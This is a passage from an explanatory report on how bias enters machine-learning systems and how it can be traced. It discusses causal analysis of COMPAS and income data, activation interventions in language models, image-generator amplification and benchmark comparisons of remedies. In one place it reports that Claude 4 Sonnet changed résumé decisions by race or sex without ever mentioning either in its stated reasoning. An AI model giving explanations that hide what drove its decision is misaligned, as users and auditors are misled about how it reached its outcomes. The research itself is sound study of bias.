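Most of the deep biases were already present after pretraining, and nearly all the later growth was in shallow biases. An auditor who uses a single prompt can't tell deep biases from shallow ones.

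Pretraining can also influence later stages indirectly, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built from different base models favoured different values, even when the source and amount of later training data were the same. A bias that seems to come from training on preferences may therefore have started in the pretraining of the reward model's base model.

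### Tracing an answer to particular documents

Even if researchers know which stage is responsible for a bias, they may not find the documents that caused it. Vo and colleagues searched Olmo 3's fine-tuning data for examples that could explain 1,590 strong preferences, but could trace only a small fraction to a single example. A preference may come from thousands of texts, each of which has little effect on its own.

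Some researchers use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training example had more or less weight. This takes much less computation than retraining the model without each example in turn.

Different methods of attributing an output to training data can give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company in a dispute over the source of a bias would have a reason to do this.

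A more convincing test is to change the documents and train again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a procedure for this:

1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour, such as linking certain jobs to men.
2. Find training documents that might have caused it, such as those that mention the jobs alongside a pronoun.
3. Edit those documents, for example by swapping "he" and "she", and repeat that part of the training from a saved copy of the model.
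4. Compare the new model with the original.

A difference would show that the edited feature was a cause, though not necessarily the only one. Nadkarni and colleagues found that existing ways of selecting documents did not fully explain the model's biases. Some causes may lie in documents that never mention the job, or in how the model generalises from many texts. The procedure also requires the training data in their original order and saved copies of the model, which few developers release.

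Researchers can repeat all of pretraining for small models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that added a copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, with the gender reversed. This made the training text about 59% longer and clearly reduced gender bias. In a control experiment, adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences reduced bias only slightly, which shows that the balance of the text mattered, not just its length. It is uncertain whether the effect would be as large in a model trained on trillions of words.

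### Changing the model's internal activations

Researchers can also look for causes inside a finished model. The model's own explanations are unreliable. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model never mentioned race or sex in its stated reasoning.

A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers. Researchers can often train a simple classifier to detect a person's likely sex from these numbers. This shows that the model represents the person's likely sex, but the model may not use it in its answer. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

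Jesse Vig and colleagues introduced causal mediation analysis to the study of gender bias in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They treated the parts of the GPT-2 language model as mediators between a word and the model's response. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) describes the procedure. The researcher first runs the model on a sentence about a nurse and records how likely it is to continue with "he" or "she". The researcher then runs it with "nurse" changed to "man" and saves one component's output. Finally, the researcher reruns the original sentence, replacing that component's output with the saved one.

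Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 10% and "she" 40% for the original sentence, a ratio of 0.25. If the swap changes these to 15% and 30%, the ratio doubles to 0.5. The indirect effect through that component is 0.5/0.25 − 1 = 1, or a 100% increase. The survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) reports that Vig and colleagues found the effects concentrated in a small part of the network. GPT-2 is now very old, but researchers still use the same basic method.

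A later student project, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026), shows why the intervention is necessary. D'Souza trained classifiers to recognise stereotypes from the activations of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. But switching off the neurons that contributed most to the classifiers' predictions had little effect on how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. Either the models didn't rely on those neurons, or other neurons carried the same information.

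Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed a direction that runs across many neurons. They gave each model short texts about people of different races and calculated the average activations for white and Black people. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, defined a "race direction". They did the same for sex. As the model read a résumé, they set its position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

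new activation = old activation − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose the average position along the race direction is 6 for white people and 2 for Black people. The midpoint is 4, so the researchers would move résumés at 5.5 and 2.5 to 4, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They made this change in every layer and for every piece of text.

They tested it on four open models, in the realistic settings where written instructions had failed. It reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. This is good evidence that the models' decisions depended on information along those directions. In settings without bias, the share of candidates each model accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, which suggests that the gaps didn't shrink just because the models had stopped working properly.

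The method also worked when race was only implied. When the researchers replaced candidates' names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Differences in the colleges' prestige could also have explained this gap, but intervening on a race direction derived from separate texts removed most of it, which suggests that the models were responding largely to race.

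The intervention modestly reduced accuracy on a general test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 0.5 points in two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two versions of Gemma 3. It requires access to the model's internals, so a commercial model's developer could apply it, but an employer using the model over the internet couldn't. The tests covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, and they generally left out detailed job descriptions. The intervention also doesn't show how the models learned to favour one group, since it would work the same way whether they learned this in pretraining or later.

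### An image generator that seemed to exaggerate its data

Comparing a model with its training data can suggest the wrong cause. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a program that creates images from written descriptions. They compared its pictures of people in 62 occupations with pictures from its training data, a public collection of images and captions called LAION. They measured amplification as:

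amplification = distance of the generated images from 50% women − distance of the training images from 50% women

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points from an even split, so the apparent amplification is 15 points. The average across all the occupations was 12.57 points. The model seemed to have exaggerated the stereotypes in its data.

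However, the researchers had asked for "a photo of the face of an engineer" without mentioning sex, but many training captions did mention it, especially when the person's sex was unusual for the job. For example, captions specified the sex of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

Suppose a dataset has pictures of 200 female and 800 male mechanics, and the captions mention sex more often for women than for men. The captions that don't mention sex belong to 64 women and 560 men, so women make up about 10% of these pictures, compared with 20% of the whole set. A model that learned perfectly from these captions would show women about 10% of the time when asked for "a mechanic". It would seem to have halved the share of women, although it had added no bias. In the real data, women also appeared in about 10% of the images of engineers whose captions didn't mention sex, the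 same share as in the generated images.

Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. A caption that mentions a "president" might refer to the head of a company or a sports team, while the model usually drew a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts.

| Training images and prompts compared | Average amplification, in points |
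|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention sex | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't mention sex | 4.35 |
| All captions, with the same captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions that don't mention sex, used as prompts | 2.05 |

The mismatch between captions and prompts therefore explained about two-thirds of the original figure, even with the prompts unchanged. The 0.68 in the table makes the model look a little better than it should, because many of those captions specified which sex to draw. The 2.05 figure better reflects what the model does when the sex is not specified. Some amplification remained, and the researchers could not examine the data used to train the separate program that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret text.

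The same problem may affect Thaler and colleagues' finding that a pretrained language model exaggerated the imbalance in its data. They compared sentences from all kinds of documents with the model's responses to a particular set of prompts, and discarded responses that mentioned both sexes or neither. Matching the texts more closely might reduce the apparent exaggeration there too.

Stable Diffusion still showed men in 90% of its pictures of engineers, but these findings change where a developer should look for a remedy. Altering the training method to prevent exaggeration would address only a small part of the imbalance. Adding more pictures of female engineers might also do little if their captions all say "female engineer", because the training data would still contain few women labelled simply as engineers.

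## How far can a causal explanation be trusted?

A causal explanation of a disparity depends on assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm. The causal graph may have the wrong arrows, or the records may lack an important variable. "The effect of race" may also be too poorly defined to measure. Name-swap experiments largely avoid wrong arrows and missing variables, but researchers still have to define what changing someone's race means.

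### When methods draw different graphs

Analysts often draw a causal graph from their knowledge of the subject, but they can also use causal discovery, in which software infers the arrows from patterns in the data. Several graphs typically fit the same observations, as Traag and Waltman (2022) note in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*. Suppose education and pay are related overall but unrelated among people in the same occupation. Education may lead people into occupations that determine their pay, or occupation may come first and affect both pay and education, for example because some employers fund courses. Either explanation would fit the data. Outside knowledge can rule out some graphs, such as one in which a person's salary at 40 affects their schooling at 15.

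Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Humility* how much the choice of method can matter. They ran three standard causal discovery methods on the UCI Adult dataset, which researchers commonly use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Method | How it works | Paths to salary |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes any that disappears when other variables are held fixed | From sex, a direct path and several indirect ones, through marital status, family role, type of employer and working hours |
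| GES | Adds and removes arrows to find the graph with the best score for fit and simplicity | From sex, a direct path; from race, none |
| FCI | Works like PC, but allows for unrecorded variables that affect two recorded ones | Only from marital status, among the four attributes studied (race, sex, age and marital status) |

An analyst who ran only GES might report that race has no effect on pay, while one who ran only FCI could not confirm an effect of race, sex or age. Zanna and colleagues do not claim that the three graphs are equally plausible. PC and GES both assume that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones. This is hard to believe of income data that lacks inherited wealth and access to good schools. FCI does not make this assumption, so its results are easier to defend, although they leave the analyst with little to report.

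A missing arrow is not evidence that there is no effect. The group may be too small for the method to detect a link, or the effect may run through something nobody recorded. Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose employers pay members of a group $2,000 less for the same work, but members earn $2,000 more because they work longer hours. Group membership and pay will look unrelated, so PC will remove the link between them.

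Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, ran FCI on ProPublica's COMPAS records and refined the result with background knowledge. The final graph has no causal path from race to the COMPAS score, either directly or through criminal record. It links the two only through unrecorded common causes, such as where people live. The direct and indirect effects of race are therefore zero by construction, and the spurious effect accounts for the entire 25-percentage-point gap between Black defendants and everyone else.

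Using a different graph, Plečko and Bareinboim had found direct, indirect and spurious parts of 6.0, 7.7 and 3.8 points. The two studies compared different groups and defined the outcome differently, so the totals should differ, but the zeros come from the graph. The zeros also mean that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, which a vendor could easily quote as proof that the tool does not discriminate. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect should still count as unfair, because nobody knows everything it contains.

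### Causal Cards

Zanna and colleagues worry that qualifications like these disappear when analysts pass their findings to managers, lawyers and auditors. They propose that a short document, a Causal Card, should accompany each causal claim about fairness. It has six fields:

1. The decision under review, the people affected, and the exact claim.
2. The graph or graphs considered, and whether they came from experts or from software.
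3. The assumptions and known omissions that could change the conclusion.
4. Whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives, and which choices change it.
5. The status of the claim: stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved.
6. What the organisation decided to do about it.

The status applies to one claim, because the same graph may support one arrow well and another poorly. The team's sample card for the income data marks the claim as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved". It lists inherited wealth, labour-market segmentation and past exclusion among the omissions, and includes advice against drawing a firm conclusion from any single method.

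The team has not tested whether anyone would read the cards or act differently because of them. A card can list only the omissions that somebody thought of. Its main benefit may be giving outsiders a specific assumption to challenge.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Even if all the arrows between recorded variables in a causal graph are right, an unrecorded confounder may distort the result. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong that confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

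Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants from group A and 50% of applicants from group B with the same recorded characteristics. The 10-point gap could be discrimination, but loan officers may also have seen something missing from the records, such as regular savings. By the omitted-variable formula, the part of the gap explained by savings equals the effect of having regular savings on approval, multiplied by the difference in how common they are in the two groups. The table shows how many points of the gap would remain after subtracting that part.

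| Effect of savings on the chance of approval | Savings 10 points more common in A | 25 points more common | 50 points more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 points | 6 | 0 | −10 |

In the last cell, the bank would in fact be favouring group B.

To judge which cells are realistic, the analyst can compare savings with a recorded variable. Suppose a steady job raises the chance of approval by 20 points and is 15 points more common in group A, so it accounts for 3 points. If savings matter no more than that, in either direction, the true effect of group lies between 7 and 13 points. These bounds are the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and the assumption. Savings would have to account for more than three times as much as a steady job to explain the whole gap. That makes discrimination more likely but doesn't prove it, because the most important factor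 may be one that nobody recorded.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives bounds of this kind for the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity. The method limits hidden confounding with a number, Γ (gamma). With two groups, this limit means that, among people with the same recorded background, no hidden trait is more than Γ times as common in one group as in the other. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding and the bounds on each part shrink to a single figure.

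Applied to the bank, with groups of equal size, this kind of limit gives the following bounds:

| Γ | Effect of belonging to group B instead of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points less likely to get a loan |
| 1.1 | 6 to 14 points less likely |
| 1.25 | 0 to 19 points less likely |
| 1.5 | Between 25 points less likely and 8 points more likely |

A Γ of only 1.25 is enough to explain the whole gap because the method does not limit how strongly the hidden trait affects approval. In the worst case, the trait alone decides every application, and 60% of group A and 50% of group B have it. The trait is then missing in 40% of A and 50% of B, a ratio of 1.25. An analyst who can argue that no single trait has that much influence can defend narrower bounds.

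Schröder and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with known effects. The bounds contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough, while estimates that ignored hidden confounding were wrong. In one test, an ordinary prediction model had a direct effect of 6 to 14 points. A model trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden confounding still had an average direct effect of 5 to 6 points, although this varied a lot between runs. When the researchers trained a model to keep even the worst case small, the range fell to 0 to 1 points.

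They also used a US survey of inmates to predict prison sentences for drug offenders. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the model trained for the worst case predicted similar sentences for both groups. But that model was trained to make similar predictions, and nobody knows the true effects in that survey. So the result shows that the method can run on real records, but not that its graph or value of Γ was right. The analyst cannot determine the correct Γ from the data alone, and if it is set too low, the bounds may exclude the true value.

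Rho and colleagues' method simulates thousands of combinations of hidden influences and mechanisms that could have produced the data, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The analyst doesn't have to choose a strength for the confounder. In a simulated dataset of 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. The ranges leave out the most extreme 5% of the simulated explanations, so they are not worst-case bounds.

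In the COMPAS data, the method revealed little about age. Defendants over 30 were 20 points less likely than younger ones to get a high score, but the spurious part of that gap could lie anywhere from −26 to 32 points. Even the sign of the direct effect of being over 30 depended on how it was defined. One version ranged from −24 to 0 points, while another, averaged over all defendants, ranged from about 0 to 10. The range for the spurious effect of race was much narrower, at 23 to 28 points, but mainly because the graph had already ruled out the other two effects, so a narrow range can come from a strong assumption rather than from the data.

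### When the fairness measure itself is uncertain

Simple comparisons of error rates between groups need no causal graph, but they do require accurate records. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, applied sensitivity analysis to these comparisons. They looked for three problems in 14 datasets that researchers often use to test fairness methods:

- a label that imperfectly measures the real outcome, in 69% of the datasets
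- missing people or outcomes, in 85%
- a policy of the organisation's own that affects the outcome, in 85%. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes its members more likely to default.

Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

The researchers then trained a model on the Adult income data to satisfy equalized odds (equal error rates). They calculated how badly it might violate that standard if up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population were missing. The upper bound on the violation reached the highest possible value, so the test could no longer rule out the most extreme unfairness.

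Such small errors can matter so much because they may all fall within one small group. Suppose 1,000 records include 40 women with high incomes. If 50 labels are wrong, they could include the labels of all 40 women, making the model's measured error rate for high-earning women meaningless. This is a worst case, and real errors are rarely so concentrated. An analyst who knows how the errors arise can narrow the bounds.

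Across the 14 datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure. It does not use the labels, so label errors cannot affect it. Predictive parity, Northpointe's standard, was the least robust. But demographic parity also ignores whether the predictions are correct, so its robustness doesn't make it the right standard.

Fawkes and colleagues also showed how a single assumption can make a result look more certain than it is. The COMPAS data leave out undetected offences. If police miss reoffenders at random within each racial group, the ones they catch are representative of all reoffenders in that group, so an analyst can calculate the group's actual false negative rate. But if the chance of being caught depends on characteristics that also affect the score, such as where someone lives, the analyst can calculate only a range. Removing one arrow from the graph turns that range into a single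 number. The researchers therefore recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time, to see which ones produce the conclusion.

### What would it mean to change only someone's race or sex?

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises an objection to causal models that more data could not answer. These models assume modularity, which means that one part of a system can change while the rest stays the same. To find the direct effect of sex at Berkeley, for example, an analyst imagines changing an applicant's sex while keeping the same choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this treats sex as a physical trait with separate social effects, when the social category of sex partly consists of those supposed effects. In their view, part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people see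 mathematics as a subject for men.

In this argument, a cause is different from a constituent, which is part of what a thing is. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but August doesn't cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because it is part of what summer is. Similarly, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is. An individual Catholic can skip Mass. But if all Catholics replaced Mass with a Saturday service at a temple, "Catholic" would mean something else, and there would be no reason to expect being Catholic to affect people's lives as it does now.

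Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also ask why discrimination by sex is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and unkind, but most people would not consider this the same kind of wrong as rejecting women. The difference is that earlobes don't affect which careers people are encouraged to pursue or how others treat them. If they did, rejecting people for their earlobes would be discrimination in the full sense. The wrongness of the "direct effect" therefore depends on the social patterns that the analyst holds fixed when calculating that effect. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the distinction between direct and indirect effects can't have the moral significance that lawyers and computer scientists often give it.

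In an earlier, related argument, Kohler-Hausmann claims in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the problem goes beyond the practical difficulty of changing a person's race. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the point with a résumé that lists Howard University, a historically Black college. If an experimenter changes the applicant from Black to white, the entry for Howard means something different to an employer. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) adds that two people with identical résumés may not be equally able, because a person with fewer opportunities may have needed more ability to produce the same résumé. An audit that finds equal treatment of identical résumés could therefore miss an injustice.

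The objection also matters in court. In 2020, the US Supreme Court described the usual test for sex discrimination at work as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If nobody can change sex alone, it is unclear what that test measures.

### Replies to the objection

One reply, proposed by Greiner and Rubin (2011) in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to study the effect of the decision-maker's perception of a person's race or sex instead of the person's actual race or sex. The cause then begins when an employer first perceives an applicant's race, and everything before that, including the applicant's schooling, counts as background.

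Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that replacing race with an employer's perception of race works only for some causal paths. An employer's perception today can't explain why an applicant lacked opportunities ten years ago, so it can't replace race in a graph that includes the indirect path through qualifications. Weinberger suggests describing the experiments, such as those that swap applicants' names, as changing a signal of race. Swapping a name tests for racial discrimination because employers treat the name as information about race. The researcher must still defend the choice of signal and say exactly what the experiment changed.

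This reply suits audits of language models, where the auditor can state exactly which words changed. The conclusion is narrower than "race caused the rejection", but it is often enough to show that a system needs repair. According to *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, researchers who run such tests still rely on a theory of what race is and a view of what fair treatment requires, and rarely acknowledge either. In a name-swap audit, for example, someone has to decide that an applicant's name should not affect the outcome but their college may.

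Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, break race into elements, some of which researchers can vary or compare. They recommend either measuring the effect of exposure to a racial cue or comparing members of the same racial group who differ in one element, such as dialect or neighbourhood. The political scientist Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, welcomed an earlier version of this approach but suspected that such studies change the conditions in which people encounter race, rather than race itself or its elements.

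Mossé and colleagues keep race itself as a cause by using two levels of description. Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its particular shade, but we can still say that redness causes the pecking. Likewise, race can be a cause even though changing it always means changing some of the features that make it up. The analyst must list those features openly, and people who disagree with the list can say why.

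This approach also tests whether race has a single effect. If nearly all the ways of changing the lower-level features have about the same effect, the analyst can summarise them as one effect of race. Llama 3.1 8B responded in opposite ways to Black names and African American English, which suggests that such a summary may not always be possible. These responses came from different tasks, but if the same pattern appeared within one task, a single figure for the effect of race would be misleading, and the auditor should report the effect of each signal separately.

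A more modest option is to use causal models only to compare policies. A bank can estimate how its approval rates would change if it stopped using postcodes, without imagining that any applicant's race were different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism mostly doesn't apply to this use. They object to questions such as how race would affect people if Black and white families lived in similar neighbourhoods, because the answers don't necessarily show whether a practice is discriminatory today. But an analyst who only compares policies cannot claim to have measured discrimination. Predictions about large changes are also doubtful, because a reform that ended residential segregation might change what race means and how people respond to it.

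*Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues that the conditions for inferring a cause are often not met for race, so it is reasonable to suspend judgement about whether race is one. Traag and Waltman think this difficulty is no reason to abandon the research. They point out that a similar problem arises with the claim that interdisciplinary papers get fewer citations, since nobody can make a paper more interdisciplinary without changing its topic or methods. They accept that they have no definitive answer.

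In practice, the objection is strongest against the claim that a "direct effect" of race, calculated from observational records, measures all the discrimination that matters. It is weaker against an experiment that changes a specified signal and records the result.

### What an analyst can claim when models disagree

When several defensible models give different answers, the analyst should match the strength of each claim to its support. The three statuses on a Causal Card are a reasonable guide. If a claim holds under all plausible alternatives, it is stable, and the analyst can state it plainly. If it depends on a disputed choice, the analyst should state that choice in the same sentence. If the evidence isn't enough to choose between the explanations, the analyst should report the claim as "unresolved" and describe what evidence would help.

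For COMPAS, an analyst can state plainly that Black defendants received high scores more often, because this difference was measured directly and needs no causal model. The direct effect of race depends on the analyst's assumptions, since it is 6 points under one causal graph and zero under another. The role of background factors in the age gap is unresolved, because the range of possible effects includes large ones in both directions.

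The wording matters most when an analysis finds nothing. Such an analysis may support the statement "This method found no path from race to salary in these variables", but it does not support the broader claim "Race does not affect salary". Zanna and colleagues add that an organisation should never certify its system as fair just because an analysis under one model did not establish unfairness.

People can act on possible discrimination before they are sure of its cause. Zanna and colleagues argue that the response should depend on how serious and reversible the possible harm is, as well as how certain the cause is, so a risk of serious discrimination can justify precautions. A court that can't tell which COMPAS graph is right could still require the company to disclose how the score uses each answer, which would help to settle whether race has a direct effect.

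Organisations may also exploit uncertainty by playing it down when they want a system approved and stressing it when they want to postpone a repair. Zanna and colleagues offer no general rule for which graphs are plausible enough to include, so a company could change an unwelcome finding from "stable" to "unresolved" by adding a weak graph that contradicts it. If the company filled in the card honestly, a critic could at least see which graph it had added and ask why.

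## Which technical remedies have been tested, and against which causes?

Developers can try to reduce a disparity by changing the training data, the training itself, or how a model's scores lead to decisions. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, collected 341 publications on such methods and sorted the methods by whether they act before, during or after training. This grouping shows when to apply a method but not which cause it addresses, so the table sorts the remedies by cause.

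| Suspected cause | Remedy | When it misses the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few or unrepresentative records | Collect more records, or change how much each one counts | The label is wrong, or the features reveal little about one group's outcomes |
| Distorted labels | Correct the labels or predict something else | Nobody has a better measure of the outcome |
| A missing or harmful variable | Add or remove it | Other features act as proxies for what developers removed |
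| A model that reproduces a group difference | Penalise the difference during training | The difference comes from faulty records, which remain faulty |
| A badly chosen cut-off | Set a separate cut-off for each group | The scores rank people badly within a group |
| An unfair influence of group on decisions | Block the causal path it takes | The causal graph is wrong |

Some of these remedies act on the cause directly. When researchers trained the health-care model on illness instead of cost, for example, the Black share of selected patients nearly doubled. Others act on the disparity, whatever produced it. A constraint on training usually adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

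prediction error + λ × disparity

The developer chooses λ, and a larger value penalizes the gap more heavily. Adversarial debiasing instead trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's outputs, and trains the first model to make that prediction harder. Either method can shrink a gap without revealing its cause.

Developers can also block a causal path, as path-specific fairness requires. The edits to language models' activations described earlier have a similar aim, but they remove information about race or sex inside the model rather than using a causal graph of people's lives.

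### A worked example of reweighting

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed a method called reweighting, which changes how much each record counts in training. Suppose a company has performance ratings for 50 people from group A and 50 from group B. Supervisors gave favourable ratings to 30 people in A and 10 in B, or 40% of everyone. If ratings were unrelated to group, each group would have 20 favourable ratings and 30 unfavourable ones. Each record's weight is the expected number of its kind divided by the actual number:

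| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, favourable | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Group B, favourable | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Group A, unfavourable | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Group B, unfavourable | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |

After weighting, both groups count as 40% favourable, so the model no longer learns that members of group B generally get worse ratings.

This method suits labels distorted by prejudice. If the two groups do equally good work and supervisors mark group B down, the gap in ratings is an error and the weights remove it. But the correction is crude because it gives the same weight to everyone in a group with the same rating. For any given set of features, it multiplies group B's odds of a favourable rating by 2/0.75, or about 2.7. This can fully repair the labels only if prejudice lowered the odds by the same factor for everyone in group B. If supervisors marked down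 mainly people with foreign accents, those people would still rank below equally good colleagues in the same group.

Reweighting does not fix uninformative features. Suppose nothing in the company's records separates good workers in group B from poor ones, so the model has no basis for distinguishing between the 50 people. A model that takes group membership as an input would give each of them a 20% chance of a favourable rating before reweighting and 40% afterwards. The average would now match group A's, but the model still couldn't identify the good workers unless the company measured something new.

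The weights can also introduce an error. If the labels accurately recorded loan repayment and only 20% of group B repaid, the reweighted model would wrongly predict a 40% repayment rate for that group.

### Comparisons on benchmark data

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods, counting variants separately. They used five public datasets to set eight tasks, such as predicting income or reoffending while reducing disparity by sex or race. They applied nearly every method to all eight tasks with seven types of model, and repeated each combination 50 times. They measured four kinds of disparity and 11 aspects of predictive performance.

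On average, the methods significantly reduced disparity in 46% of cases and significantly reduced performance in 53%. Both disparity and performance got worse in 25% of results.

Reweighting gave the best balance in this part of the study. In 77% of results, it reduced the disparity and either improved performance or reduced it less than a crude baseline would have. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest it does well because it leaves the features and labels unchanged. Another method, learning fair representations, re-encodes each record to hide the person's group. It reduced disparity more often than any other method, in 71% of cases, but caused a large drop in performance in 89%.

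A method could also succeed on one fairness measure and fail on another. Reject option classification changes the decisions a model is least certain about, usually in favour of the disadvantaged group. One version was designed to equalise the groups' rates of favourable decisions. It worsened both accuracy and the gap in those rates in 1.3% of results, but it worsened both accuracy and the gap in error rates in 22.6%.

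These results are a weak guide to which remedy suits which cause, because nobody had established what caused the disparities in the datasets. A method might fail because it works badly or because it addresses the wrong cause. The study also measured performance against the recorded labels, so if those labels reflect prejudice, a method that corrects it will look less accurate. Finally, public datasets cannot show what happens in a working system. The next section describes Amsterdam's trial, which could show this.

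A larger comparison favoured separate cut-offs. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records. In the main experiments, they used US census surveys to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. For each task, they tried 20 combinations of model and fairness method, with 50 settings each. They then took the model with the most accurate underlying scores and set a separate cut-off for each racial group to maximise accuracy for a given gap in error rates. At every size of gap, this was at least as accurate as every other model they trained.

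Many researchers had assumed that more sophisticated methods would do better. Cruz and Hardt identify two errors in earlier comparisons. Some compared methods that started from different models, so a new method could win because its model was better. In others, separate cut-offs had to make error rates exactly equal, while competing methods could leave a gap.

To compare methods on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt use "unprocessing". They take a model trained to be fair and choose the cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They can then apply the same fairness requirement to those scores as to any other model's.

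These differences may partly explain why Chen, Zhang and colleagues got poor results from a related method. Their version randomly changed some finished yes-or-no decisions to equalise error rates, and it achieved the best trade-off in only 4% of scenarios. Moving the cut-off on a score is less wasteful because it changes the decisions closest to the cut-off.

Cruz and Hardt tested only equal error rates and only data in tables, so their result may not hold for images or text. Separate cut-offs require the organisation to know each person's group and to treat people with the same score differently, which could itself count as disparate treatment. They also leave the scores unchanged, so if a health-care score predicts cost, new cut-offs can equalise the errors in predicting cost but will not make the score measure illness.

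### Do the remedies hold up when the data change?

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested whether small changes in a dataset could reverse a remedy's effect. They ran causal discovery software on six datasets and usually got several possible causal graphs for each. They then generated artificial datasets from these graphs and searched for two similar datasets in which a remedy had different effects. They measured the gap between groups in how often a model correctly identified people with a favourable outcome.

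Separate cut-offs held up in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, and a method called calibrated equalized odds held up in 2. In one test on income data, separate cut-offs narrowed the gap by 10 percentage points in one artificial dataset and widened it by 27 in another. On data about students' results, separate cut-offs held up with all three types of model. The effects of other common practices, such as selecting features, varied much less when the team tested them on the original datasets alone. An ordinary test could therefore make a practice look more reliable than it is.

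The search was designed to find failures, so these counts do not mean that separate cut-offs fail two-thirds of the time in practice. Some of the graphs are also hard to believe. One has an arrow from occupation to sex, which the team defends by saying that a person's job can shape how society perceives gender. But the dataset records people's sex, which their job does not change. The results still give developers a good reason to recheck their cut-offs when the population changes.

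### A smaller gap that helps nobody

A remedy may close a gap between groups without helping anyone. Suppose a medical model misses 10% of ill patients in group A and 20% in group B.

| Change | Missed in A | Missed in B | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Ignore some of the model's warnings about group A | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Add a measurement that is informative about group B | 10% | 12% | 2 |

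Ignoring the warnings gives the smallest gap, but it harms group A and helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down. The extra measurement leaves a small gap but finds 8 more of every 100 ill patients in group B.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a crude baseline that shows how easily a gap can close without helping anyone. It replaces a randomly chosen share of a model's decisions with the most common outcome in the data. Suppose a bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and most applicants in its records were refused. Replacing half its decisions with refusals lowers the approval rates to 30% and 20%, which halves the gap without approving anyone who had been refused. If the bank refuses everyone, the approval rates and both kinds of error rate are equal across the groups. When the researchers tried to reduce the disparity by sex in income predictions, 15% of results reduced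 the gap but had a worse trade-off than this baseline.

Comparing overall error rates can expose the problem. In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, predicting that nobody will reoffend would be wrong for 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, leaving a 12-percentage-point gap.

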